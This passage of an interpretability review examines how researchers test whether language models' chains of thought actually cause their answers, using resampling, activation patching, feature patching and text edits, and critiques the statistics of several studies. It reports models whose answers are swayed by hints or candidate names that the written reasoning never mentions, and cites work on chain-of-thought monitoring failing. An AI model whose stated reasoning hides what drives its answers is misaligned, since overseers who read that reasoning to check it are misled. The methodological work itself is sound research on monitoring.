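Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can influence an answer through a chain that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues used resampling to find where in the chain this happens. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answer each of a set of multiple-choice questions from MMLU 100 times with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong option, and 100 times without it. On 40 questions, the remark raised the share of rollouts choosing that option by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, the researchers picked one chain that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

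They then cut this chain after each sentence, appended the text before the cut to the original question, with the hint removed, and ran 100 rollouts. Suppose the hint favours B. If the model chooses B in 20% of rollouts after the first few sentences and in 60% after half the chain, the text between those two points has made the model more likely to choose B, because the prompt no longer includes the hint.

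The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The unhinted model did not immediately reject the reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They think the hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back over a step, rather than making the model secretly settle on B and then write a false justification. Across all their chains, the word "Wait", which often marks backtracking, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

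The rising curve is only weak evidence for nudged reasoning, because the researchers chose only chains that ended in the hinted answer. If a model without any hint wrote a chain ending in B, cutting and resampling that chain would also produce B more often the later the cut. Comparing the transplanted chains with unhinted chains that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the curve is due to the hint. The finding about "Wait" doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the full set of chains.

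### The cost of resampling

Resampling a chain of 100 sentences takes 10,000 rollouts at 100 per sentence. If the average continuation has 1,500 tokens, the model must write 15 million tokens to score one chain. A forced answer needs only a few tokens, and attention blocking needs one extra pass over the chain for each sentence. Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to studying chains afterwards than to monitoring a model as it works.

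*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes replacing resampling with probes, which take less compute. The probes use a model's internal states to predict which sentences would score as important under resampling. Training them still requires rollouts, and any faults in the resampling scores will carry over to the probes' predictions.

Another way to save is to spread the rollouts over many chains. Macar and colleagues did this when they asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés and varied only the candidate's name, which suggested a particular gender and ethnicity. For each résumé and name, they collected 500 chains and resampled just once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" answers:

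effect of a group = average of (yes rate after the sentence − yes rate before it)

A single rollout tells us almost nothing about the effect of one sentence, but the average over a large group can be precise. Sentences reminding the model that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the yes rate by 1 to 8 points for all eight résumés. The researchers report that calling a candidate overqualified counted against the candidate. But in their detailed results, "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the yes rate by about one point for four résumés, while "So maybe he's too senior" lowered it by 2.7 points for another. Each effect is relative to how likely the chain was to end in yes before the sentence, so a mild "maybe" can raise the rate if the model was already likely to say no.

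The chains almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but the names changed which points the model raised. The largest difference in decisions was between Black women and white men. On average, the presence or absence of the sentence groups accounted for 77.5% of that difference. This figure comes from a regression rather than resampling, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. It suggests that much of the bias passed through the text, but doesn't show which sentences caused it.

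### When do two sentences mean the same thing?

The filtered scores depend on a similarity threshold. In the math study, the researchers set it at 0.8, the median similarity between the original sentences and their rewrites. Because it is the median, half the rewrites count as different, whatever they mean. A lower threshold would leave fewer rewrites and noisier scores, and a higher one would let in more paraphrases.

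The similarity measure could also affect the contrast between planning and calculation by making calculations look less important than they are. "3 × 12 = 36" and "3 × 12 = 38" are almost identical, so their vectors will probably be close together. The filter may then discard the second as a repetition, even though it leads to a different answer. The rewrites that pass will tend to do something else, such as restating the question, and the model can still multiply correctly afterwards. The researchers could test this by comparing the numbers in a sentence separately from its wording.

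Resilience has the same weakness. A loose definition of similarity makes an idea seem to keep coming back, and a strict one makes it seem to disappear even when the model has only reworded it.

### What resampling cannot separate

Some of what looks like progress in a chain may come from the limit on its length. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut chains at different points and let the model write up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning. If the model starts to succeed when the chain is cut after a certain point, the text before that point may contain a decisive insight, or the remaining work may have become short enough to fit within the limit. To distinguish these explanations, Bulut also had the model start over from scratch with at least as many tokens in total.

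Bulut's test paired 89 MATH problems with two small models, making 178 combinations. In only one did the existing text give a large advantage that a fresh start could not match. That count understates how common such breakthroughs are, because 84 combinations were never solved and 43 were solvable almost from the beginning, leaving only 51 that could have shown one. In all nine cases with an exact match in total tokens, continuing the chain succeeded more often than starting again. But a larger budget usually let a fresh start catch up, so the existing text mostly saved computation. Matching total tokens would also help when testing single sentences, wherever rollouts run into a token limit.

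Resampling is also of little use once the outcome is certain. In the binary-digits problem, every rollout started after about the 74th sentence gave the right answer. All later sentences therefore score zero, including any that the model may take its answer from.

Like other edits to the text, resampling can't separate the effect of a sentence's words from that of the internal states at its tokens.

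## What does replacing the chain's internal states reveal?

Activation patching changes the internal states at the chain's tokens without changing the words. Ana's chain still reads "3 × 12 = 36", but from some layer onwards the model uses states from a different run.

### How a patch works

The donor run supplies the states and the recipient run receives them. Suppose the recipient text is Ana's usual chain, and the donor text is the same except that its first line ends in 38. The procedure is as follows:

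1. Run the model on the recipient text and record the probability of 29.
2. Run it on the donor text and save the residual stream at every token and layer.
3. Run the recipient text again. After a chosen layer, overwrite the residual stream at the chosen tokens with the states saved from the same layer of the donor run, then let the remaining layers work as usual.
4. Record the probability of 29 again and compare it with the first value.

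Some studies count correct answers, some compare the full distributions over the next token, and some report the change in the answer's probability or log-probability. A drop of 1 nat in log-probability means the probability fell to 37% of its earlier value.

Researchers often call the run that shows the behaviour of interest the clean run and the other the corrupted run. The clean run can be either the donor or the recipient. Moving states from a worse run into the chain run tests whether the chain's states were necessary, while moving the chain's states into a run without a chain tests whether they are sufficient.

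The choice of donor also affects what a result means:

- **A corrupted chain** differs from the original in one step. Its tokens line up with the recipient's, so the patch tests the content of that step.
- **A counterfactual chain** belongs to a slightly different question, such as the one in which Ana gives away 8 pens. The researcher can then predict the new answer, 28, as well as a loss of confidence in 29.
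- **A run without a chain** lacks everything the chain added, but it also has no tokens that correspond to the chain's. The replacement states have to come from other words, and the mismatch may lower the answer's probability by itself.

Patching one step leaves the later text in place. If the model can still read "29" from an unpatched token, the patched step may seem unimportant, for the same reason it might if its text were edited.

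### Why the layer matters

Attention from later tokens uses a chain token's internal states at many layers, so the effect of a patch can depend on the layer where it is applied. For example, an attention head in layer 12 uses the states that layer 11 produced. If that head carries the 36 to the position where the model subtracts, patching the chain token's state after layer 5 changes the head's input, but patching it after layer 20 does not.

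The result of a patch is known in advance at either end of the network. Replacing the chain's token embeddings before the first layer amounts to editing the text. A patch on chain tokens after the last layer has no effect on the answer, because there are no later attention heads to carry the change to other tokens.

Suppose a patch on Ana's first line lowers the log-probability of 29 by 3.0 nats when applied before the first layer, 2.8 after layer 10, 0.4 after layer 20 and 0 after the last layer. Most of the information later tokens use from that line probably reaches them between layers 10 and 20. The last patch would have no effect even if the answer depended entirely on that line, because no layers remain to carry the change to later tokens. An average over all layers therefore mixes layers where the patch could affect the answer with layers where it could not.

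### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, turned such patches into a score for each layer, the CoT Mediation Index or CMI. Their recipient is a prompt that contains a chain, and their donor is the same question without one. They patch the chain's tokens and record the drop in the answer's log-probability, D. As a control, they patch an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the chain and average the drop over several draws, which gives D′. If a patch raises the probability, they count the drop as zero. The score is

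CMI = max(0, D − D′) / max(D + D′, 0.001)

and they set it to zero if D + D′ is below 0.0001, to avoid scoring numerical noise. With drops of 1.2 and 0.3 nats,

CMI = (1.2 − 0.3) / (1.2 + 0.3) = 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6

The score measures how specific the effect is to the chain, not its size. A drop of 0.001 nats, a 0.1% change in the probability, scores 1 if the control drop is zero. A drop of 3 nats scores only 0.2 if the control drop is 2 nats.

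These are the results on StrategyQA, averaged over layers and 20 prompts:

| Model | Layers listed | Mean CMI | Share of layers above zero, per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 32 | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 32 | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 0.0555 | 8.21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 36 | 0.0452 | 5.14% |
| DialoGPT-large | 36 | 0.0137 | 1.94% |
| phi-2 | 32 | 0.0107 | 2.66% |
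| Qwen3-0.6B | 32 | 0.0107 | 2.66% |
| phi-1_5 | 24 | 0.0092 | 1.25% |
| phi-4 | 40 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical, including the layers where the paper finds an effect (29 to 31). Two models from different developers are unlikely to match exactly, so one row is probably a copying error. The Qwen3-0.6B row is more likely to be the wrong one, because that model has only 28 layers.

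The score for Qwen3-8B comes from a single combination of prompt and layer. Twenty prompts and 36 layers make 720 combinations, and 0.14% of 720 is one. A mean of 0.0014 implies that this combination, at layer 33, scored about 1.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning matters more than size, because Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored far above phi-4, which is nearly four times as large. But the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models, which were also trained to reason in writing, scored lowest.

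The design gives another reason for caution. The "chain" in these prompts consists of facts, subquestions and evidence supplied with the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step." The model wrote none of this text, so the scores measure reliance on background material.

The control is also weaker than it looks. Both prompts begin with the same question, and a model's states at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so donor and recipient have identical states throughout the question. A control patch there changes nothing and gives a drop of zero, which pushes the score towards 1 whenever the chain patch has any effect.

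The chain patch has the opposite problem, because it may insert the answer it is supposed to remove. The donor states come from the same token positions in a shorter prompt, where the question is followed by "Final answer" and then the answer itself. Inserting the answer would raise the probability, and the method would record no effect.

Some models also show an effect in what appears to be their last layer, where patching chain tokens cannot affect the answer. The layer numbers may be off by one. Another possible cause is that the procedure patches the last few tokens of the prompt when it fails to find the chain, and these can include the token from which the model predicts its answer.

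The paper warns that a low score does not prove the model bypassed the chain. The model may have moved information from the chain to other tokens in earlier layers, so a score near zero at one layer means only that the states at the chain's tokens no longer affect the answer by that layer.

Scores varied more between tasks than between models. DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot model, averaged about 0.37 on 20 GSM8K problems, compared with 0.014 on StrategyQA. The paper suggests that problems needing more computation score higher, but the problem whose correct answer had the second-lowest probability scored zero. On ten TruthfulQA questions, no score exceeded 0.01. Those prompts included the instruction to think step by step but no reasoning, so there was no chain to bypass.

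### Moving chain states into a direct answer

The reverse experiment avoids the problem of missing tokens because it needs only one position in which to put a state. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems with a chain. They then told each model to give only the answer, and replaced the state at the last token of that prompt with the state from a single chain token. After the patch, the model could generate up to 400 tokens.

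LLaMA solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain and 8.7% without one. With patching, LLaMA solved 99.5% and Qwen solved 99.7%, if a problem counts as solved when any patch gives the right answer. The researchers tried every chain token at about half the layers, or nearly 3,000 attempts for a typical LLaMA chain. A single patch succeeded in only roughly 20–34% of cases, depending on the model and the depth.

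After a patch, LLaMA was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out a full solution, but only 10.8% of the time when it answered immediately, barely more than without a patch. This suggests that most successful states prompted the model to reason from the question, which it still had, and need not have contained the answer.

The positions where patching worked best fit this reading. Patches from the first quarter of LLaMA's chains succeeded 33.6% of the time and those from the last quarter 22.0%, although the model has usually done little of the calculation in the first quarter. Patches using states at verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for states at the results of calculations. When the researchers allowed fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, too few for a long solution, patches from the last quarter succeeded most often.

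Mehrafarin and colleagues found that patching also recovered the correct answer in all but six of about 200 cases where LLaMA's original chain had got it wrong. They infer that the states held information the chain didn't use. But a model that reasons afresh up to 3,000 times will often solve a problem it failed once. Stronger evidence is that a correct chain had a higher share of successful patches than an incorrect one 82% of the time.

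The researchers also replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and only 20.7% of those patches still gave the right answer, so the chain's states did more than disturb the model. But to judge the 99.5%, we would need to know how many problems random vectors solve in the same number of attempts.

A follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the experiment to 25 tasks. On average, 17% of LLaMA's chain states and 28% of Qwen's led to the right answer when patched. For each question, the researchers averaged the successful states and the failed ones separately. They then rotated the last state of the direct-answer prompt to point in the chosen direction, keeping its length the same:

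| Direction of the last state | Accuracy, LLaMA | Accuracy, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46% | 52% |
| Average of failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Average of successful states | 80% | 82% |
| Successful average minus half the failed average | 85% | 86% |
| Average of those directions over the whole task | 46% | 50% |

With full chains, the models scored 69% and 77%. The failed states are a better control than random vectors because they come from the same chain and layer and resemble ordinary states.

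The researchers used the correct answers to sort the states into successful and unsuccessful groups. On a true-or-false question, the states that lead to "true" may simply be the ones that encode "true". Mehrafarin and Konstas treat 85% as a demonstration that a suitable direction exists for most questions, and they acknowledge that a first attempt to predict the direction from the question alone brought no improvement. The result doesn't show that the model could have done without its chain.

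### Patching many attention heads together

A chain spreads information over many tokens, so a single state may carry too little of it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) patched the output of one attention head at a time, moving through the chain token by token. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 short math problems from the SVAMP dataset. They inserted each chain state into a run without a chain, at the position just after "The answer is".

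Patching any single head changed the result little, so the researchers grouped the chain's tokens by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group, and patched them all together. They measured the distance from the chain run with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to 0.693. The patch reduced this distance from 0.3865 to 0.2415, a little over a third.

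Their second measure uses the margin M, the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token:

recovery = (M patched − M without chain) / (M with chain − M without chain)

If the margin is 2 with a chain, −3 without one and −1 after the patch, recovery is 2/5, or 0.4. The ratio is unstable when the chain barely changes the margin, because the denominator is then close to zero.

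States from a different problem's chain also moved the model towards the chain run, but less. Part of the effect was therefore not specific to the problem, and may reflect a general shift towards how the model answers after reasoning. Random activations did not reproduce the improvement, but that control had fewer chances to succeed because the researchers drew one random vector per head, while the real procedure could choose among states from many kinds of token.

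Dura and colleagues then switched off the selected heads while the model wrote its chain, and accuracy fell from 65.6% to zero. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 37.5%. But switching off heads selected for their response to random activations did almost as much damage as switching off the original selection, reducing accuracy to 12.5%, or four problems out of 32. Many of the selected heads may be ones the model needs for any coherent output, and the researchers list keeping the answer format and separating the question from the worked example among the functions that failed.

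Testing one chain token took about 30 seconds on a single processor, even with this small model. Researchers also use gradients to approximate patching, partly because patching is slow.

### Patching separate features

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria applied activation patching to models' written explanations in 2024. An internal state mixes many pieces of information, and a patch normally replaces all of them. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) object that most such work intervenes on whole layers or components, which makes it hard to tell which information mattered.

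They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

a = σ(W r + b)

r̂ = V a + c

Here r is the original state, a is the list of feature strengths, and r̂ is the reconstruction. W, b, V and c are learned, and σ is a function that helps keep most strengths at zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as subtraction or the number 36. A researcher can change one strength in a, convert the list back into a state and let the model continue.

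Chen and colleagues ran models on GSM8K problems with and without chain-of-thought prompts, then moved features from the first set of runs into the second. This raised the log-probability of the correct answer in Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters. In a version with 70 million parameters, moving features had no reliable benefit and often did harm. In the larger model, however, features chosen at random often worked better than those that differed most between the two prompts, and in one comparison they raised the gain from 1.2 to 4.3.

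The researchers conclude that useful information is spread over many moderately active features, but their method suggests another explanation. They trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so a feature in one dictionary need not correspond to the same-numbered feature in the other. If the features don't match, there is little reason for the top-ranked ones to do better than random ones. The patch also replaced features before the model had written any reasoning, in layer 2 at the last token of a chain-of-thought prompt containing three worked examples. The experiment therefore tests the effect of those examples, not whether the answer depends on a chain the model wrote.

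Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, avoided the matching problem by using one autoencoder for both the direct run and the run with a chain. They identified the features active at the answer position in both runs, removed them from the direct run, and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Across five models and four datasets, removing these shared features had a large effect, generally strongest in the middle to late layers. Removing the same number of unshared features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change.

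This control is good evidence that the shared features matter for the answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer depends on the chain. Wang and colleagues included only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain. The model must therefore prepare to write the same option in both runs, so any feature that represents "the answer is B" will be shared and important, even if the chain had no effect on the answer.

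### What to compare a patch with

The choice of comparison can reverse the interpretation of a successful patch. Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, studied problems that a model solved normally but got wrong when the prompt contained misleading material. Tai replaced the state at the first generated token, at one layer, with the state from the normal run. This restored many correct answers, which researchers would usually take as a sign that the patch had put back the missing information. Tai then repeated the patch with three other donors, on 100 problems for each row:

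| Model and type of misleading prompt | Normal run, same layer | Random vector | All zeros | Normal run, other layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, puzzle | 45% | 42.3% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzle | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B, wrong worked examples | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |

Without a patch every figure would be zero, because Tai selected problems where the misleading prompt had changed the model's answer from right to wrong. In the two puzzle rows, random vectors did about as well as the correct states, so most of the recovery probably came from disrupting the path to the wrong answer. With wrong worked examples, the correct states did better than random vectors by 18 percentage points (95% interval: 8 to 28).

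Tai also proves that no analysis of normal-run donors alone can tell these cases apart. Two models could respond identically to those donors at every layer and still respond differently to random donors.

The studies above suggest several controls for patches on a chain:

- **Random positions.** Patch the same number of tokens outside the chain, and check that the donor and recipient states actually differ there.
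- **Matched donors.** Use random vectors of the same length, states from another problem, and states from the same chain that should not help. Each needs the same number of attempts as the real patch.
- **Positions after the answer.** Information never moves backwards through the text, so a patch on later tokens must have no effect. If it has one, the code is patching the wrong place.
- **The whole range of layers.** Report the effect at each depth, because a zero in late layers is expected whatever the model did earlier.

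The third control catches errors in the code but doesn't rule out general disruption, for which the other donors are necessary.

### States the model never produces

Even a well-matched patch can create a combination of states that would not occur in any normal run. Suppose the donor's first line contains 38 and a researcher copies only the state at that number into Ana's chain. The patched state represents 38, while the states around it still reflect 36. This combination did not occur in training, and the model's answer may change because of the conflict. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect it to be worst in deep layers, where the states mix information from many sources.

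Keeping a state's length the same, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did, removes one kind of abnormality but doesn't guarantee that the state suits its new position. In Tai's third row, states that the model had produced itself, but that came from the wrong layer, restored only 12% of answers, far fewer than random noise did.

In a related objection to patching individual features, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that changing part of a state can affect the output through something other than the feature the researcher meant to change. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this happens because networks spread information over many dimensions, and that patching can still find real structure. Chen and colleagues describe both positions and continue to use such patches.

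Disrupting the model normally makes a correct answer less likely, so disruption seems a poor explanation for patches that restore one. But on Tai's puzzle prompts, disruption alone restored the correct answer. A restored answer is therefore convincing evidence for an effect of the patch's content only if equally unnatural donors fail to restore it.

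## Do patching and text editing give the same verdict on the same steps?

Text edits and patches usually appear in separate studies, with different models and problems, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. An experiment from September 2026 applied both to the same steps of the same chains. It used Qwen3-4B and lookup problems made of invented words, so the model couldn't answer from memory.

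### One set of steps, two tests

Suppose a prompt includes four links: dax leads to wug, wug to tove, tove to fep, and mib to sorn. The question is which word is three links from dax. The model writes "dax leads to wug. wug leads to tove. tove leads to fep." and answers fep. Each link is called a hop, and the problems in the experiment had two to six hops.

To test the second step, the researchers change the fact behind it so that wug leads to mib. In this donor run, the chain goes through mib and ends at sorn. Then, in the original run, they replace the residual stream at one layer, at the tokens that state the second step, with the donor run's states. The text still reads "tove", and the step passes only if the answer changes to sorn. For the text-editing test, they change the written word instead.

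| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Share that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |
| Patch the step at the most responsive layer | 76.9% (± 2.8) |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch random positions | 11.3% |

In 111 cases only the text edit changed the answer, and in 14 only the patch did. Together with the percentages, these counts imply about 850 steps, divided roughly as follows:

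| | Patch changed the answer | Patch did not |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit changed the answer | 640 | 111 |
| Text edit did not | 14 | 86 |

The two tests therefore agreed on about 85% of steps. Unrelated tests with the same pass rates would agree on about 71%. The split of 111 to 14 is far too uneven to be due to chance, so text editing found more dependence in this experiment.

The researchers treat the 83% for prompt facts as the most a patch could achieve, and report that the model's own steps reach 96% of it. But 76.9 divided by 83 is 93%, or 91% after subtracting the random rate from both figures. A result of 96% would need a ceiling of about 80%, which may come from a different subset of problems. The ceiling is also lower than the rate for text edits. The right answer depends on every fact along the path, so the 17% of patches that fail to change it probably reflect the limits of patching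 more than the model's behavior.

On the easiest problems, the gap between the two tests reached 20 points. The patching rate for Qwen3-4B stayed fairly level as the number of hops grew, but the rate for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 68% with two hops to 30% with six, averaging 54.8%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because a smaller model can follow the changed step and then make a mistake in a later lookup. But the average step in a six-hop chain has only two or three lookups after it, so such mistakes would have to be very common to explain the whole drop.

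### What a predicted answer adds

Requiring one particular answer makes a successful patch more convincing, because damaging the model's states could easily stop it from answering fep but would rarely make it answer sorn. This requirement largely avoids the problem with Tai's puzzle prompts, where random vectors restored as many correct answers as real states did. It helps less when there are few possible answers, since any disruption that changes the answer to a yes-or-no question produces the predicted one.

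A failed prediction is harder to interpret. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, used the same criterion with text edits. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write out long multiplications, replaced one intermediate number, and calculated what the answer should then be. In one case, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as predicted. Many failures occurred because the model took a shortcut when multiplying by 1, copying the other number and ignoring the altered carry. In other failures, the model used the altered value but later made an addition or copying error. Both count as failures under this criterion, but only the shortcuts show that the model didn't use the value.

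The task can also matter more than the choice between editing and patching. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited structured reasoning, such as a marking scheme filled in with true and false, from which a fixed rule gives the final answer. They tested twelve models with their built-in reasoning modes off. Qwen3-4B gave the answer that the edited structure implied at these rates:

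| Task | Structure edited | Followed the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Answers to subquestions | 78% |
| Chemistry grading | True-or-false marking scheme | 74% |
| Checking statements against tables | Database query | 59% |
| Predicting a program's output | Record of each variable's value | 22% |

The 56-point range is about five times the gap between editing and patching in the lookup experiment. On the programming task, Qwen3-235B followed only 17% of edits, although its answers matched its own unedited records 74% of the time. A strong model can work out a short program's output from the source code, so it doesn't need the record.

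Most models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. A study that only inserts errors may therefore overestimate how well a person could steer a model by correcting its reasoning.

Models failed to follow some edits because the rule was hard to apply. When Somov and colleagues let the models pass the structure to a tool that applied the rule, the gap between consistency before the edit and consistency both before and after it mostly fell below 0.03. The size of this improvement is uncertain, because the paper gives the gap without the tool for Qwen3-8B on fact-checking as 0.63 in one place and 0.41 in another. The tool also changes what the test measures, because the model only has to copy the edited structure into a tool call. This doesn't show that the model would use the structure when working out the answer itself.

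### Does text editing overstate dependence?

The lookup researchers conclude that text editing overstates the model's dependence on its steps by 11.4 points. That conclusion depends on the patch removing everything the model could use from the original step, but a patch at one layer does not remove all of it.

Attention heads below the patched layer still read tove, while a text edit changes what every layer reads. The 111 steps where only the edit worked may therefore be ones the model reads partly in lower layers. The researchers also report patching results only for the layer with the best overall rate, so they miss steps that respond only at some other layer.

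Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, patched every layer of Qwen3-8B on a thyroid disease diagnosis task. They took chains that the model had written without knowing one detail about the patient, restored that detail to the prompt, and forced an answer at the point where the model had settled on one. In one version, they kept only the chain's words fixed. In the other, they also kept the stored keys and values at every layer, so the new detail could not alter the chain's internal states.

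| Detail added to the prompt | Direct effect, only words fixed | Direct effect, words and states fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Query about the drug thyroxine | 22% of total effect | 14% of total effect |
| Patient's sex | 8% of total effect | 7% of total effect |

For the thyroxine query, over a third of the effect that seemed to bypass the chain had passed through the chain's internal states. For the sex query, there was hardly any difference between fixing the words and fixing the states. The two methods can therefore give different answers even when the chain's text is identical. Each row is based on only 13 or 14 patients, though with 1,000 chains for each.

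Patching every layer is still not enough if the experimenter leaves later tokens unchanged. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models a rule, such as allowing a customer to cancel an order only while it is pending, and then changed the order's status to shipped. Replacing the keys and values of the status alone had almost no effect on an immediate decision, because the tokens after it still held the conclusion the model had drawn from the old status. Recomputing those tokens fully restored the correct decision. When Qwen3-8B wrote a chain of thought before deciding, replacing the status alone was enough, because the model read the status again as it wrote.

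Patching a step in the middle of a chain can fail in the same way, so after either a patch or a text edit, the researcher has to let the model regenerate the rest of the chain. Li found one partial exception. When the task is little more than looking up a value, that value's own states have more influence.

### An experiment that could decide

A text edit is a patch at every layer, because editing "tove" to "mib" replaces all the states at that position with those the model computes for "mib" in the original context. The lookup experiment's donor differs only in that, in its prompt, wug leads to mib, so the written step agrees with the prompt.

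To find out why the two tests disagree, researchers could patch the same steps at every layer with states from the donor run, let the model write the rest, and require the same predicted answer in each test. The gap then divides into two parts:

edit − one-layer patch = (edit − all-layer patch) + (all-layer patch − one-layer patch)

The first part is the effect of using states from a context that agrees with the new step. The second is the effect that the one-layer patch missed. If the all-layer patch changed the answer for 87% of steps, 10.1 points of the gap would come from the missing layers and only 1.2 from the context, so there would be little reason to say that text editing overstates dependence. If the all-layer patch stayed at 77%, the missing layers would not explain the gap, and the researchers' conclusion would be more plausible.

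It would take less work to patch other layers for only the 111 disputed steps. If this changes the answer for most of them, the one-layer test patched the wrong layer.

### When patches find more dependence than edits

The two methods can also disagree in the opposite direction. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B adding three-digit numbers. They put 256 chains of thought into a standard form, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546." Changing the second 511 to 611 should make a model that relies on that number write 641 next.

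With a text edit, the model did so in only 21.1% of cases. Kang and colleagues then left the text unchanged and patched in states from a problem whose chain contained 611. When they patched layers 5 to 19, the model mostly wrote the predicted number. At earlier and later layers, it mostly kept to the original. Whether the same step looks important therefore depends on the layer.

The researchers think the model detects the error in its early layers and then shifts attention away from it. To test this, they edited the text again while forcing the model to use attention weights saved from other problems. They also tried changing both copies of the number, and subtracting from the edited token's state a direction that another study had linked to backtracking.

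| Change to the chain | Model wrote the predicted number |
|---|---|
| First 511 edited | 9.4% |
| Second 511 edited | 21.1% |
| Both edited | 100% |
| Second edited, attention weights from unaltered chains | 73.3% |
| Second edited, attention weights from altered chains | 14.7% |
| Second edited, backtracking direction subtracted | 56.6% |

The two rows with saved attention weights are a good comparison because both use weights from different problems. The large difference between them suggests that the edit changed where the model attended to get the number. The backtracking result fits this, but the researchers call it inconclusive. The average difference between edited and unedited states hardly pointed in that direction.

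When both copies are changed, the chain contains the false sum 111 + 400 = 611, but the model still continues from 611 in 100% of cases. It evidently reacts to a mismatch between the copies, not to the wrong sum. The copies agree in an ordinary chain, so the 21.1% figure greatly understates how much the model uses them. Researchers who edit only one copy of a repeated number can therefore mistake the model's reaction to the inconsistency they introduced for independence from the text.

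This also affects how to interpret the proposed all-layer patch. Kang and colleagues patched every layer up to a chosen one and saw much the same pattern as when they patched single layers. They conclude that the model marks the edited number as suspect in that number's own states, and that later donor states remove the mark. For this step, the source of the states mattered more than the number of layers patched.

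The pattern was weaker for most other steps. When the model restated the final sum, it followed the edit less often with saved attention weights of either kind than without them. The researchers suspect that mismatched weights damage the model's processing, which could also affect the 73.3% figure.

In the lookup experiment, text edits worked 88.2% of the time even though the edited step contradicted the prompt. Invented words may explain part of the contrast. GPT-OSS-20B can add the numbers itself and has several places to find the right result, while Qwen3-4B can reject "mib" only by going back to the original fact. Text editing can therefore show more dependence than patching on one task and less on another, so no fixed correction will convert one score into the other.

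### Two opposite verdicts on Qwen3-4B

Patching alone has also produced opposite results for the same model. Qwen3-4B depended on 76.9% of its steps in the lookup experiment, but its CoT Mediation Index on StrategyQA was 0.0000. Qwen3-1.7B scored lower than Qwen3-4B on the lookups (54.8%) but higher on StrategyQA (0.0555).

The two experiments differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Lookup experiment | StrategyQA experiment |
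|---|---|---|
| Task | Following links between invented words | Yes-or-no questions about general knowledge |
| Text patched | Steps the model wrote | Facts and subquestions from the dataset |
| Donor | Same problem with one fact changed | Same question without a chain |
| Positions | Tokens that state one step | The whole supplied chain |
| Outcome | Answer changes to the predicted word | Answer's log-probability falls more than with a control patch |
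| Layers reported | Most responsive layer | Average over all layers |

The last row can't explain the contrast, because Qwen3-4B scored zero at every layer on StrategyQA. The task could explain it, because the model may be able to answer a general-knowledge question from what it learned in training, without the supplied facts or a chain of thought.

The donor is at least as likely a cause. In the lookup experiment, the donor's states represent a specific alternative, so a successful patch has an obvious result. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used a donor that offered no such alternative and could insert the answer the patch was meant to make less likely. The StrategyQA score is therefore poor evidence that Qwen3-4B ignores its reasoning.

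Researchers could separate these causes by calculating the CoT Mediation Index on the lookup chains, where they know which patches change the answer. If the index stayed near zero, the problem would be its donor or its formula. If it rose, they could repeat the procedure on the model's own StrategyQA chains to see whether the low score came from the questions or from text the model hadn't written.

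## What can gradients show, and do they match the effect of interventions?

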